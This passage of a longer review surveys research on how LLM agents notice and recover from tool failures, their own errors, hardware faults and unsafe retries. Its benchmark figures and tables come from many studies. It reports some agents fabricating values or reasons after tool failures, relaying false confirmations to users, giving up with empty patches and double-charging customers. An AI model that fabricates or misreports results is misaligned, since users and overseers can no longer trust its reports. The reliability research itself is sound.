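The paper averages this cost over all runs and counts those without a fault as zero, which lowers the average for models that reach the fault less often. On C1 tasks with quiet permanent faults, the average cost is 77 percent for Qwen3.5-35B and 92 percent for Claude Sonnet 4.6, although Claude recovered about twice as often (12.6 against 6.4 percent). The published rates imply that Qwen reached the fault in 78 of the 100 tasks and Claude in 95. Dividing by the number of runs with a fault, as the recovery rate does, would remove this distortion.

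The table gives success rates without faults, then recovery rates when the prompt warned that tools might fail. All figures are percentages averaged over the four levels.

| Model | Success without faults | Loud, transient | Loud, permanent | Quiet, transient | Quiet, permanent |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MiniMax-M2.7 | 57 | 58 | 28 | 10 | 12 |
| Qwen3.5-35B | 42 | 81 | 26 | 13 | 8 |
| Qwen3.6-27B | 42 | 80 | 33 | 17 | 12 |
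| Qwen3.5-397B | 42 | 83 | 34 | 15 | 9 |
| GLM-5.1 | 76 | 75 | 39 | 16 | 18 |
| DeepSeek-V4-Pro | 70 | 90 | 48 | 29 | 22 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 77 | 91 | 39 | 30 | 27 |
| GPT-5.5 | 70 | 85 | 44 | 65 | 21 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 71 | 90 | 53 | 55 | 29 |

Agents usually recovered when the tool returned an error message and a retry was enough. Making the faults silent lowered the average recovery rate by 53.8 percentage points for transient faults and 20.5 for permanent ones, or about 37 overall. The drop was smaller for permanent faults mainly because agents already recovered poorly from them when the tool returned an error message.

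Having one alternative helped more than having many. With the standard prompt, DeepSeek-V4-Pro recovered from 14 percent of loud permanent faults in C1, where stopping was the only correct response. It recovered from 68 percent in C2, 38 percent in C3 and 30 percent in C4, where the alternatives are longer and harder to piece together.

### What the warning in the prompt does

ToolMaze's standard prompt tells the agent to complete every part of the request and does not mention failures. The other version warns that tools may fail or return unexpected data, and tells the agent to consider whether each result makes sense. It also points out that different tools may do the same job, and tells the agent to stop and report which step failed if nothing works.

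This made a large difference for the strongest models. Averaged over the four kinds of fault, Claude Sonnet 4.6's success rate rose from 21.9 to 42.0 percent and Gemini 3.1 Pro's from 26.4 to 46.3 percent. Gemini's recovery rate on quiet transient faults rose from 8 to 55 percent, so it could evidently detect many of the corrupted results once it had a reason to check them. MiniMax-M2.7's rate on the same faults fell slightly, from 11 to 10 percent.

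Some of the gain arises because the warning also tells the agent that stopping is acceptable, which the standard prompt does not. In C1 tasks with a loud permanent fault, Gemini's success rate rose from 9 to 60 percent, even though the explicit error message left nothing to detect. The low scores under the standard prompt therefore partly measure obedience to an instruction to finish everything. Permission to stop can also reduce recovery. With the warning, GPT-5.5's recovery rate on loud permanent faults in C3 fell from 11 to 5 percent, perhaps because it gave up when another route was available.

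### Fault tolerance and model size

Zhu and colleagues also compared their six open-weight models by size. For each tenfold increase in parameters (the values a model learns in training), the success rate without faults rose by 17.85 percentage points and the recovery rate by 4.88. The paper's main finding is that fault tolerance improves 3.66 times more slowly with scale than basic task success, which is the ratio of these two increases.

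Six models from four developers are weak evidence for such a precise ratio. Qwen3.5-397B has about eleven times as many parameters as Qwen3.5-35B, yet the two solved almost the same share of fault-free tasks. Differences between developers may explain the fitted trend as much as size does.

Iannillo and colleagues made a cleaner comparison, using two sizes of the same model, gpt-oss. Under faults, the 120-billion-parameter version kept no larger a share of its fault-free score than the 20-billion-parameter version. It also completed 91.1 percent of its runs under faults, against 95.6 percent for the smaller version, though that difference could be due to chance. Both studies suggest that a larger model does not necessarily handle broken tools better, but neither establishes a general rate.

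### Errors of the agent's own kind

Tool faults are easy to control, but they differ from agents' own mistakes. *CUA-Recovery* (Hu, Li et al., 2026) examined 619 failed runs of six agents on long desktop tasks. Planning and perception errors, such as taking records from the wrong year, caused 57.3 percent of the failures, while execution errors, such as a misplaced click, caused only 19.1 percent. The median error became evident 17 steps after the agent made it. An injected timeout, by contrast, is visible at once. When an agent makes its own error, its context also contains reasoning that supports the error, and later work may already depend on it.

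Researchers can reproduce such errors by giving an agent a run that has already gone wrong. Letta, a company that builds agents with long-term memory, describes an early version in *Introducing Recovery-Bench* (2025). A weak model, GPT-4o mini, first attempted tasks from Terminal-Bench. Letta then started stronger models in the environments left by the failed runs and gave them the record of what GPT-4o mini had done. The stronger models averaged 11.2 percent, compared with 26.3 percent on the ordinary benchmark.

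The ranking changed too. Claude Sonnet 4 led the ordinary benchmark with 34.8 percent but came third in recovery, while GPT-5 scored 20.2 percent on the ordinary benchmark but came first in recovery. *Recovery-Bench*, the scholarly version, concludes in its abstract that resilience to a corrupted context is separate from ordinary performance. The comparison covers only five models, all from 2025, so the change in ranking is suggestive at most.

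Letta also varied what the new agent received. The damaged environment alone lowered scores, adding a summary of the earlier actions lowered them further, and adding the full record of actions instead lowered them most. This comparison is more informative than the headline fall from 26.3 to 11.2 percent, which may partly reflect the choice of tasks, since Recovery-Bench contains only tasks that GPT-4o mini failed and these are likely to be harder than average. A better baseline would be the scores of agents starting fresh on the same tasks.

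In *Recovering Policy-Induced Errors*, Bu, Liu and colleagues (2026) controlled the errors more tightly. A policy-induced error comes from the agent's own choice of action. Their benchmark, GUI-RobustEval, has 1,216 test cases built from failed runs on OSWorld. For each failure, human experts found the step that caused it and repaired any earlier, unrelated mistakes. The software then replays the run up to the wrong action, continues for zero, one, three or five more steps, and lets another agent take over.

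| Agent | Success at depth 0 | Depth 1 | Depth 3 | Depth 5 | Recognised the error |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.1 | 23.4% | 16.5% | 13.1% | 11.2% | 33.9% |
| GPT-5.1 with Jedi-7B | 55.8% | 44.2% | 32.2% | 29.1% | 34.6% |
| Qwen3-VL-Plus | 55.1% | 46.1% | 36.9% | 33.5% | 65.4% |
| OpenCUA-32B | 45.5% | 37.2% | 28.6% | 25.9% | 50.3% |

The longer the mistaken run continued before the handover, the less often the new agent finished the task. The paper describes depth 0 inconsistently, once as the state just after the wrong action and once as an error-free history. Under either description, the new agent finished less often at depth 5 than at depth 1.

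The first two rows show that a recovery score also measures ordinary skill. Both agents plan with GPT-5.1, and they recognise errors about equally often, but the second uses a separate model, Jedi-7B, to find the right place on the screen to click. The second agent's success rate is more than twice as high at every depth. GPT-5.1 on its own may choose the right next step but be unable to carry it out.

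In both benchmarks, the agent usually inherits another model's mistakes. Hu and colleagues instead restarted agents from states in their own failed runs, up to 25 steps after the error, without telling them that anything was wrong. The benchmark has 2,250 such states. GPT-5.5 had the best result, completing the task in at least one of three attempts from 25.5 percent of the states 20 steps after the error. Claude Opus 4.8 did not exceed 7.7 percent at any distance from the error. From a clean start, these agents complete most shorter tasks of the same sort (85.0 percent for GPT-5.5 and 68.9 percent for Claude, also with three attempts).

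The gap between those figures overstates the damage, because the recovery cases are longer workflows that the agent had already failed once, and some may be too hard for it. Comparisons between depths also need care, since 602 cases were available at depth 0 but only 231 at depth 25, and the cases that drop out may differ from those that remain.

### Faults inside the model

Rubey, Coalson and colleagues (2026), in *How Do Hardware Faults Manifest Differently in LLM Agents?*, injected faults into the model rather than its tools. In each faulted run, they flipped two bits in one randomly chosen model parameter, as a memory error might. The damage lasted for the whole run, so the agent had to recover using the same faulty model that had made the error. The study covers 6,814 runs, including more than 2,400 without faults.

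The researchers measured recovery on AgentDojo, a set of multi-turn tool-use tasks, and counted an agent as having recovered from an error if it still completed the task. After a malformed tool call, Qwen3.6-27B recovered in 24.4 percent of runs and Qwen3.8-27B in 25.9 percent, but Granite4.1-30B recovered in only 3.3 percent.

The agent recovered in two ways. Sometimes it saw that its intended change had not happened and sent a corrected call. Other times it compared its call with the tool's schema, which describes the inputs the tool accepts, found the mismatch and rewrote the call. Both depend on information that arrives or remains in the context after the error, so a test that stops at the model's first faulty output would miss both kinds of recovery.

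No agent recovered from a "token storm", in which the model repeats a single token until it reaches its output limit. This is partly because AgentDojo ends a run when the model's output contains no valid action, as in a storm. If the harness discarded the output and prompted the model again, some agents might recover, although the damaged parameter could well cause another storm.

Faults increased Qwen3.6-27B's output by 38.0 percent overall, but 96.0 percent of the extra tokens came from runs with token storms, none of which recovered. Nearly all the extra computation was therefore wasted, although the study presents it as necessary for recovery. Malformed calls appear in 61.4 percent of Qwen3.8-27B's faulted runs and 11.0 percent of Qwen3.6-27B's, but without the rate in clean runs, it's impossible to tell how many the faults caused.

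### Whether the agent could have known

Suppose a tool returns a false value and the agent uses it. A tester may conclude that the agent trusts its tools too much, but that conclusion requires evidence that the agent had some way to tell. He, Dong and colleagues (2026), in *SSCBench*, turn this requirement into a rule about timing. Let $T_E$ be the step at which information that contradicts the fault has fully entered the agent's context, and $T_S$ the first step after the faulty result at which the agent uses the affected fact. A run can show that an agent relied on a fault despite timely evidence only if

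$$T_E < T_S$$

The contradicting information must also come from a source at least as authoritative as the faulty result, concern the same item in the same state, and be unaffected by the injection. It must be enough, together with what the agent already knows, to refute the false value.

In one of the benchmark's four kinds of fault, an agent tries to change an airline reservation and the tool reports success, but the reservation does not change. The agent can discover this by rereading the reservation. He and colleagues included a case only after showing that an agent could find the evidence in time using the normal tools. They collected 1,191 faulted runs with five models and used the first run of each case for their main analysis.

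Of 141 such runs with the reservation fault, 101 (72 percent) relied on the false confirmation. In 57 of those 101 runs, the agent never saw the unchanged reservation, and in another 27 it saw it only after acting on the false report or repeating it to the user. The agent had the evidence in time in only 17 runs, so the 72 percent figure overstates how often agents ignored the truth.

Agents saw the unchanged reservation in time in 57 of the 141 runs, but still relied on the false confirmation in 17 of those, about 30 percent. They relied on it in all of the other 84 runs. The main weakness was failing to check, rather than ignoring what a check showed. DeepSeek-V4-Pro never reread the reservation in time and accepted the false confirmation in all 30 of its runs, whereas GPT-5.6-luna saw the unchanged reservation in time in all 29 of its runs and accepted the false confirmation once.

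Small details of the interface can change how often agents check. When the researchers removed a cue that prompted agents to reread the reservation, the number of runs with such a check fell from 61 to 18 out of 115, and in those 18 the check came too late. The number of runs that relied on the false report rose from 76 to all 115. ToolMaze's quiet faults avoid most of this difficulty because the faulty result itself is meant to contain the evidence. For example, an agent that reads a price of minus 50 dollars can doubt it without checking a second source.

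## Testing whether an agent notices an error

The outcome of a run does not show whether the agent noticed an error. Neither does a change of plan, because agents can change plans for unrelated reasons. Kraishan therefore recorded four things after each injected fault: whether the agent treated the tool's result as a problem, whether its next action differed from the one that failed, whether the environment ended in the right state, and whether the agent called the same tool three or more times in a row.

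### Why a test of noticing needs fault-free runs

An agent that remarks "this looks odd" after every tool call will catch every fault, but its remarks are worthless. A tester therefore also needs the false-alarm rate, which is how often the agent reports a problem when nothing is wrong. Let $H$ be the share of faulty results that the agent treats as a problem and $F$ the share of sound results that it treats the same way. If the agent would have made a share $F$ of its remarks anyway, and truly notices a share $d$ of the faults, then

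$$H = d + (1-d)F \quad\Rightarrow\quad d = \frac{H-F}{1-F}$$

Kraishan had a language model judge each case from one tool call, its result and what the agent wrote next, without telling the model whether the experiment had injected a fault. In fault-free runs, the model judged a call from the middle of the run. Kraishan also labelled 100 trials by hand without seeing the model's labels. Kraishan and the model agreed on 85.9 percent of the 92 trials that both had coded (kappa 0.69). A finer scheme, which separated acknowledging an anomaly from explaining it away, reached a kappa of only 0.47, so Kraishan bases no claims on it.

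Fault-free runs can still contain real errors, such as a message that an account has too little money. Agents acknowledged these errors 90 percent of the time. Acknowledging them is correct, so Kraishan's false-alarm rate covers only the 306 runs in which the call succeeded.

### What six models noticed

The experiment used 24 multi-step tasks and six models, with a reasoning variant and an ordinary variant from each of the Claude Haiku 4.5, DeepSeek and Qwen3 families. In 1,694 of the 1,920 trials, the fault either occurred or was not needed.

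| Tool result | Runs | Agent treated it as a problem |
|---|---|---|
| Sound | 306 | 26.8% |
| Timeout | 379 | 91.6% |
| Missing tool | 273 | 91.2% |
| Renamed parameter | 284 | 91.2% |
| All three loud failures | 936 | 91.3% |
| Quiet failure (corrupted value) | 374 | 58.8% |

Corrected for false alarms with the formula above, the share of failures the agents noticed is about 88 percent for loud failures and 44 percent for quiet ones. The correction is rough because the faults mostly occurred early in the run, while Kraishan measured false alarms in the middle, and agents may comment more often at one point than the other.

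Agents noticed the three loud failures equally often, even though the failures require quite different responses. Kraishan concludes that agents respond to the error channel rather than to the content of the result. *Fabrication After Tool Failure* (2026) supports this, finding that how often agents asserted a value they did not have, or invented a reason for withholding one, depended almost entirely on whether the tool's response signalled the failure. According to *When Tools Fail, Agents Fabricate*, agents go wrong when they first receive the faulty data and accept it without detecting a problem.

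Some of the missed corruptions may have been undetectable, since a price 30 percent too high may contradict nothing in the agent's context. The 58.8 percent therefore does not purely measure how well the agents checked.

### Reasoning variants noticed less and changed plan more

Kraishan compared each reasoning variant with its non-reasoning counterpart on the same task and fault. The table shows the difference in percentage points, which is negative where the reasoning variant scored lower.

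| | Claude | DeepSeek | Qwen | All 450 pairs |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Noticed the problem | −6.2 | −4.0 | −16.6 | −9.3 |
| Changed its next action | +4.3 | +8.7 | +17.8 | +10.4 |
| Recovered | −1.9 | −3.2 | −2.5 | −2.4 |

The difference in recovery is well within what chance could produce. Of the three families, only Qwen shows a clear difference in both noticing the error and changing its plan. DeepSeek's reasoning model sometimes wrote its tool calls as ordinary text, which the harness could not run.

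Kraishan suggests that extra deliberation helps a model think of another course of action more than it helps it check a returned value. But the pattern may partly reflect the measure. If a reasoning model works out the problem without writing about it and then makes a better call, it is counted as changing plan without noticing the error. Three pairs of models are also too few for a general claim about reasoning models.

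### Noticing and recovering

Agents recovered in 55.6 percent of trials when they noticed the problem and in 55.7 percent when they did not. This comparison mixes faults that differ in how easy they are to notice and to recover from. Corrupted values were the hardest to notice, yet agents reached the right final state in 60.4 percent of those runs, far more often than when a tool was missing. Among runs with the same kind of fault, the odds of recovery were about 1.5 times as high when the agent noticed. After Kraishan also allowed for differences between models, the ratio fell to 1.29, and an effect of that size could be due to chance.

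The high recovery rate for corrupted values may include runs in which the agent never noticed the error. The fault altered only the value the tool returned, and the score compared only the final state of the environment. If an agent reads a false fuel level and repeats it to the user, the car's actual state is still correct and the run can count as recovered. A test of quiet failures should therefore score what the agent tells the user as well as what it does.

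Agents called the same tool at least three times in a row after 12.5 to 22.2 percent of faults, depending on the kind. Most of these calls used different arguments. Agents repeated exactly the same call in less than 2 percent of faulted runs.

### Asking the agent to check

In a second set of 480 trials, Kraishan added an instruction to the prompt of the two Claude variants to briefly check, after every tool call, whether the result was what they expected. The rate of noticing errors rose by 0.6 percentage points for the ordinary variant and 2.5 for the reasoning variant, but both changes could be due to chance. For quiet failures, the rate for the two variants combined fell from 60.6 to 59.6 percent.

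In ToolMaze, by contrast, a prompt that warned of failures improved the results of all nine models, and Zhu and colleagues report gains of up to 20.8 points. Several differences could account for this:

- ToolMaze does not measure noticing, and its prompt's permission to stop and hint about alternative tools can raise scores even if agents detect no more faults.
- The ToolMaze prompt is more specific about what to check. It asks whether the expected fields are present, whether the values are reasonable and whether the data types fit the next step. Kraishan's asks only whether the result matches expectations.
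- A closer look at the result can expose ToolMaze's quiet faults, whereas many of Kraishan's corrupted values look normal.
- The gains in ToolMaze varied widely between models, and Kraishan tested the instruction on only one small pair.

The second and third differences probably matter most for noticing. Permission to stop cannot explain Gemini 3.1 Pro's large gain on quiet transient faults, because the correct response to a transient fault is to retry. Other kinds of help also affect the two sets of tasks differently. *Same Error, Different Recovery* (Woo, Conde and Reviriego, 2026) restated error messages to agents more prominently. This raised success on ToolMaze's loud failures by 10.5 to 14.2 points but had no measurable effect on Kraishan's tasks.

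### Unused evidence in failed runs

Injecting faults measures how often agents notice problems that an experimenter chose. Wang and colleagues instead examined 95 failed runs from existing collections. In each run several agents worked together, for example one that planned and others that searched the web or wrote code. The researchers traced each failure to the earliest error that contributed to it, then checked whether the agents had missed evidence contradicting that error before the failure became visible.

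Such evidence existed in 68 runs (72 percent). In 32 of them it was there before the agent made the error.

| What happened to the evidence | Runs |
|---|---|
| An agent received it and never mentioned it | 41 |
| An agent acknowledged it and carried on unchanged | 19 |
| An agent acted on it | 7 |
| Other | 1 |

The first two rows make up 88 percent of the runs with evidence. Agents failed to mention the evidence about twice as often as they acknowledged it and carried on. Separately, an agent, tool or verifier flagged a problem in 29 of the 95 runs. Some response followed in 34 runs, usually a retry or a new plan, but none fully removed the error.

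Claude, a language model, annotated all the runs, with a separate instance reading each one. The study reports no check of agreement with human annotators. It does compare Claude's starting point for each error with existing human labels of the step that decided the failure, and the two were within one step of each other in 59 percent of 88 runs. This comparison is a weak test of whether Claude judged the evidence correctly. An annotator who has read the whole run also knows how it ends, which can make an ambiguous clue look obvious.

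The choice of runs matters even more, because every run in the study failed and the annotator chose an error whose effects lasted until the failure. An error that an agent had completely removed would not have qualified, so the finding that no response worked follows almost directly from the method. The sample also leaves out agents that noticed contrary evidence and went on to succeed, so the 88 percent cannot serve as the rate at which agents in general ignore evidence. Estimating that rate would require annotating successful runs in the same way.

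In one of the two main groups, just over half of the runs ended when the model provider's content filter rejected a request. The harness then printed an answer that no agent had written. Some of those agents might have used the evidence if their runs had continued.

### Models' own errors and other people's

Wang and colleagues judged that an independent reviewer who read the unused evidence could have caught the error in 74 percent of the failed runs, but they did not test this. Such a reviewer would have an advantage over the agent if models catch errors in others' work more readily than in their own.

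Tsui (2025), in *Self-Correction Bench*, tested this by placing the same error either in the user's message or in the model's own unfinished answer. In the simplest example, the model meets the claim that 1 + 1 = 3. The other errors come from longer mathematical solutions. Tsui defines the blind spot as

$$1 - \frac{P(\text{correct answer} \mid \text{error in the model's own turn})}{P(\text{correct answer} \mid \text{same error in the user's turn})}$$

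A model's blind spot is the relative drop in its accuracy when an error is in its own answer instead of the user's message. If a model reaches the right answer 80 percent of the time when the error is in the user's message and 20 percent when it is in its own answer, its blind spot is 75 percent. The average across 14 open-weight models without reasoning training was 64.5 percent. Reasoning models had a small blind spot or none, and some did slightly better when the error was in their own answer.

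These models could evidently correct many of the errors, because they did so when the errors came from the user. Adding the word "Wait" after the error reduced the blind spot by 89.3 percent on average. Apart from the apparent author, the two conditions also differ in that a model has to begin a reply when the error is in the user's turn, but can stop writing when the error is in its own turn, where its answer may already look complete. Tsui therefore attributes the effect to the roles in the conversation rather than to authorship.

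The errors were also planted, and many are ones the model would never make. In another test, Tsui took errors that models had made and left uncorrected, and presented them as the user's. The models caught only 4.3 to 10.8 percent of these, possibly because they didn't know enough to catch the rest. The 64.5 percent is therefore not an estimate of the share of its own mistakes a model could fix if they came from someone else.

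*The Self-Correction Illusion* (Chen, Su and colleagues, 2026) removed one of these differences by asking the model to check its reasoning in every condition. Chat software labels each piece of text with a role, such as user, tool or system, so that the model can tell where it came from. The researchers put a false claim, such as 5 × 16 = 96, into the model's earlier reasoning. In some conditions they also repeated it verbatim as a user message, a tool result or an entry in a system memory. The table gives the percentage of 30 tasks in which the model explicitly identified the claim as wrong.

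| Model and task | Own reasoning only | Repeated by user | Repeated by tool | Repeated in memory |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.3-70B, arithmetic | 0 | 60 | 3 | 87 |
| Llama-3.3-70B, logic | 0 | 93 | 27 | 77 |
| Qwen2.5-72B, arithmetic | 17 | 43 | 43 | 70 |
| Claude Sonnet 4, arithmetic | 53 | 93 | 90 | 93 |
| gpt-oss-20B, arithmetic | 77 | 93 | 80 | 93 |

In 10 of 12 combinations of model and task, at least one new role produced a statistically significant increase. The best role in each of those ten added between 23 and 93 points. No role was best in every combination, and the tool role, which matters most for agents, sometimes produced almost no increase.

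Repeating the claim inside the model's own reasoning raised the rate by only 6.7 points, which could be chance, so repetition does not explain the gain. Marking the claim off from the surrounding text helped. For Qwen2.5-72B, a plain wrapper with no role raised the rate from 17 to 40 percent, and the memory role raised it to 70 percent. Warning the same model that its earlier thoughts might contain errors lowered the rate to 3 percent, so a general instruction to be careful failed here too.

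Chen and colleagues chose only tasks on which the model had first failed to correct the claim unprompted, so the gains apply to those cases, not to reasoning errors in general. The final answers showed no significant change, because the models often worked out the right answer without mentioning the false claim. Tests that detect noticing from the agent's words can therefore mislead, since changing a label can raise the score by dozens of points without clearly improving the final answers.

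Khullar, Hopkins and colleagues (2026), in *Self-Attribution Bias*, studied real errors in code that models had just written. Each model proposed a fix for a software problem and then rated its correctness. The researchers measured how often a working fix received a higher rating than a broken one, where 1 means always and 0.5 means no better than chance. The score was 0.99 when the model saw the code in a fresh conversation, 0.92 when it rated the code in the turn after writing it, and 0.89 when it rated the code in the same turn. Merely telling the model that it had written the code had little effect. An agent therefore seems to review its own work better in a fresh context than in the conversation that produced it.

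### When the software points out the problem

*Outcome Monitors* (Panthi and Abdelfattah, 2026) tests whether noticing an error is the only obstacle to recovery by having software flag errors for the agent. The software learns rules from clean runs of other tasks, for example that a price is always positive or that the flight number in a result matches the one requested. When a tool result breaks a rule, the software leaves the result in place and attaches a note that names the broken rule and lists tools that could be used to redo the step. The agent can ignore the note.

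On 80 of ToolMaze's harder tasks with quiet faults, the notes raised the success rate of four DeepSeek and Qwen models from 10.9 to 28.1 percent (from 35 to 90 of 320 runs). A fifth model, MiniMax M3, went from 5 to 20 successes in 80 runs. The agents without notes already had ToolMaze's warning that tools may fail, so the notes helped beyond that general warning.

Follow-up experiments on two DeepSeek models, using other ToolMaze tasks, suggest what that was. Every tool result carried the same general warning, with or without the list of tools.

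| Added to every tool result | Tasks completed, out of 114 |
|---|---|
| Nothing | 29 |
| A general warning | 30 |
| The same warning with a list of suitable tools | 43 |

Naming the violated property also made no detectable difference. With the list of tools included, agents completed 40 tasks when the warning named the property and 43 when it said only that the result might be unreliable. The timing of the warning seemed not to matter either. Agents completed 33 tasks when it was attached to the faulty result and 32 when it was attached to the next sound one. These experiments could have missed differences smaller than about 18 points.

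In these tasks, agents therefore seem to struggle mainly after noticing an error, when they have to find another way to do the step. The tools' descriptions do not say which tools can replace each other, so the list saves the agent from working that out. But agents may also have trouble noticing errors. A warning on every result does not tell the agent which one is wrong, and the experiments did not test a warning given only on faulty results and without the list.

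Even with the notes, agents failed in 230 of the 320 main runs. On fault-free tasks, the software occasionally raised false alarms, which helped five runs succeed and caused five others to fail. The software caught only about 46 percent of faults modelled on real incidents. The notes did not improve completion on those tasks, partly because agents already finished about two thirds of them despite the fault.

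Dip, Ouyang and Motlhabi (2026), in *Invariant-Aware Harness Enforcement to Protect LLM Agents from Silent API Failures*, found a different bottleneck, which was that the faulty result contained no sign of the error. Their agents had to count the catalogue records that met several conditions, but the service ignored one condition and returned a plausible but wrong number. Outcome Monitors were of little use because their learned rules fired in only 3.5 percent of runs with the fault, compared with 6.2 percent of runs without it.

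The harness could expose the fault by sending extra queries. If $N(A)$ is the number of records that meet condition $A$, a correct service must satisfy

$$N(A \text{ and } B) + N(A \text{ and not } B) = N(A)$$

If 120 records meet $A$ and the service ignores $B$, the left side is 240 and the right side is 120. A language model given the results of such checks flagged 82.4 percent of faulted runs and 13.9 percent of clean ones. When the agents received its verdict as advice, they still reported the suspect count in 77.4 percent of the flagged runs.

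The agents registered the warnings in some sense but still gave a number. In an earlier version of the test, their stated confidence fell from 1.00 to 0.43 after a warning, and 40 percent of their wrong answers mentioned the warning. The table shows the share of wrong answers under faults, averaged over seven open-weight models.

| What the agent received | Wrong answers |
|---|---|
| No help | 74.0% |
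| Permission to say that the count cannot be determined | 73.3% |
| A warning based on the extra queries | 70.1% |
| The warning and the permission | 18.2% |
| No access to the suspect count, which the harness withheld | 1.7% |

Neither the warning nor the permission did much alone. Together they worked well on average, but the share of wrong answers ranged from 0 to 59 percent across models. Withholding the count was far more consistent, with at most 4 percent wrong for any model, mainly because agents answered that the count could not be determined. It rarely led to correct answers.

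## How error messages and test results drive recovery

An agent that knows a step has failed still has to work out what to do instead. An error message or test result can help because, unlike a prompt to think again, it may contain information the model did not have when it made the mistake.

### Correction without outside feedback

In *Large Language Models Cannot Self-Correct Reasoning Yet*, Huang, Chen and colleagues (2023) had models answer reasoning questions, criticise their own answers and answer again. On GSM8K, a set of grade-school arithmetic problems, GPT-4's accuracy fell from 95.5 percent to 91.5 percent after one round of review and 89.0 percent after two. GPT-3.5 lost only about one point on the same problems, but its accuracy on commonsense questions fell from 75.8 to 41.8 percent after two rounds.

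Some earlier studies had found gains from self-correction. Huang and colleagues traced several of these gains to experimenters using the correct answers to stop the process as soon as the model was right. With the correct answers used this way, GPT-3.5's accuracy on GSM8K rose from 75.9 to 84.3 percent. This gave the model no information about how to solve the problems, but it kept the model from abandoning right answers and gave it another try at wrong ones. *When Does Intrinsic Self-Correction Help?* (2026) concludes more generally that improvement with outside feedback does not show that a model can find its own mistakes.

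Newer models give a more mixed picture. Zhang (2026), in *When Should LLMs Trust Their Own Revisions?*, had 29 open-weight models revise their answers without new evidence. Accuracy fell for 20 of 28 models on reading comprehension, 10 of 28 on GSM8K and 9 of 26 on causal inference. Whether revision helps depends on how often the model was right to begin with. If $A$ is the initial accuracy, $R$ the share of wrong answers that revision fixes and $H$ the share of right answers that it spoils, the change in accuracy is

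$$\Delta = (1-A)R - AH$$

On reading comprehension, Llama-3.1-70B corrected 35.0 percent of its wrong answers and changed only 5.4 percent of its right answers to wrong ones. Its accuracy still fell by 1.1 points because 89 percent of its answers were right at the start. At the same rates, a model that started at 50 percent accuracy would gain almost 15 points.

The largest gains may not reflect better reasoning. Llama-3.1-8B's score on GSM8K rose from 17.4 to 43.0 percent, but such a low starting score suggests that many first answers were unfinished or in a format the scoring software could not read. Zhang found that about half of another model's first responses had hit a length limit.

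### Four kinds of error and the right response

Tool errors do contain new information, but the right response depends on the kind of error. Woo and colleagues distinguish four:

| Kind | Example | Right next action |
|---|---|---|
| Transient | An overloaded data service returns "503 Service Unavailable" | Repeat the call, if repetition is safe |
| Fixable | A file editor rejects an edit because the text to replace is empty | Correct the call and send it again |
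| Unrecoverable | A data service refuses access because the agent has no access token | Stop and tell the user |
| Ambiguous | A file is missing | Investigate |

After the 503 error, the agent should wait a few seconds and send the same request. Nothing was wrong with the call, so rewriting it can only introduce a mistake. The empty edit will fail every time, so the agent has to open the file, copy the passage it wants to replace and put it in the call.

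Rewording a request won't supply a missing access token, so the agent should report that it needs permission. When a file is missing, the agent may have mistyped the path, an earlier step may have failed to create the file, or the user may never have provided it. Listing the folder's contents takes one step and often identifies the cause.

Smaller models often choose the wrong response to an error. Woo and colleagues tested six open models with 7 to 35 billion parameters. Five of them repeated the call after at most 37 percent of transient errors and corrected 2 to 80 percent of fixable ones. Five of the six did better when one sentence stating the right action was added to the error message, and where the error text appeared in the conversation also mattered.

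To add that sentence automatically, software has to classify the error from its wording. The team's rules produced the right advice for 29.8 percent of ToolMaze's loud failures, the wrong advice for 3.9 percent and no advice for the rest.

Stronger agents also occasionally misjudge errors. In *Knowing When to Stop* (2026), coding agents encountered a temporary environment failure in 816 runs. In ten of these runs, they escalated the problem and submitted an empty patch, although they could still have made the repair. Nine of the ten runs came from one model.

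### Timeouts and duplicate payments

Repeating a call after a timeout may be unsafe, even though the timeout looks like a transient error. The agent sees the same timeout whether the request never arrived, the service is still processing it, or the service completed it but the confirmation was lost. In UndoBench's subscription example, the charge had already gone through, so the retry charged the customer a second time.

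An agent that checks the list of charges before retrying avoids a duplicate if the first charge has already gone through. But if the service is still processing the first charge, the list won't show it, so the agent sends a second one and both go through.

*Where Does Exactly-Once Live?* (Li, 2026) measured how often agents duplicate an action, using six simulated services and nine recent models, including GPT-6 Astra and Claude Opus 5.5. The agents were instructed to perform every action exactly once. When only the confirmation was lost, the six strongest models duplicated the action in 0.5 percent of runs, because they nearly always checked whether it had gone through before retrying. When the original request was still in progress, they duplicated the action in 56 percent of runs.

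Li also proves that checking alone cannot solve the problem unless the agent knows the longest time a request can take. An agent that never retries will fail whenever the request was lost, but if it retries after a fixed time, a slower original request can still complete afterwards. With a fixed delay of 90 seconds, waiting two minutes before the check led to exactly one action in 99 percent of runs. With delays of up to two hours, waiting one hour led to exactly one action in only 84 percent.

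The standard remedy is an idempotency key, a label the agent sends with the request. The service performs each labelled request at most once and answers a repeat with the original result. *Verified Tool Calls Improve LLM Agent Reliability Under Non-Atomic Failures* (2026) computes the key from the agent's identity, the type and content of the action, and the time period. The harness should store the key rather than recompute it, because a retry in the next time period would otherwise get a different key.

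When Li made keys available for every action that needed one, the duplicate rate fell from 28 to 4 percent. None of the 432 retries that reused the original key after a slow request caused a duplicate. The remaining duplicates came from agents that sent the original request without a key or changed the key on the retry.

An agent that has a valid key may still not use it. *RetryBench* (Liu, Liu and Lu, 2026) gave GPT-5.6 Luna a valid key after a timeout, and the model reused it in all 40 trials. When the prompt also listed an invalid key as a "Candidate recovery key", Luna reused the valid key in only 10 of 40 trials and retried with the invalid one in 11. Two other GPT-5.6 models always chose correctly.

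Liu and colleagues consider a retry justified only if a valid key protects it or if reliable evidence shows that the original request ended without effect and cannot take effect later. They score the decision separately from its outcome because an unjustified retry sometimes turns out well by luck.

An idempotency key prevents a second charge, but the agent may still need to find out whether the first one happened. In *Idempotency Is Not Recovery* (Xu, 2026), a system that suppressed duplicates but did not query the outside service after a crash left all 100 completed actions unresolved.

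If a payment request that included a key times out, the agent should therefore resend it with the same key. If the request had no key, the agent should check the charges and ask a person if the original payment could still be in progress. The strongest models in Li's experiment often asked a person when a service had no way to look up past actions. They duplicated actions less often on these services (13 percent) than on services with a lookup (28 to 31 percent), where they relied on results that could be out of date.

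### Recovery rates by type of error

Snorkel AI, which supplies data and test environments to AI developers, published recovery rates for many types of error on its own coding benchmark in *Coding agents don’t need to be perfect, they need to recover* (2026). The study covers 1,805 runs by eight models, including Claude Opus 4.5 and GPT-5.2. A language model labelled about 4,000 errors in these runs, and the company reports no check against human labels.

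| Type of error | Recovery rate |
|---|---|
| Command-line errors, all types | 85% |
| No permission to run a file | 96% |
| Program crash | 41% |
| Network errors, all types | 35% |
| Connection refused | 39% |
| Server name not found | 16% |

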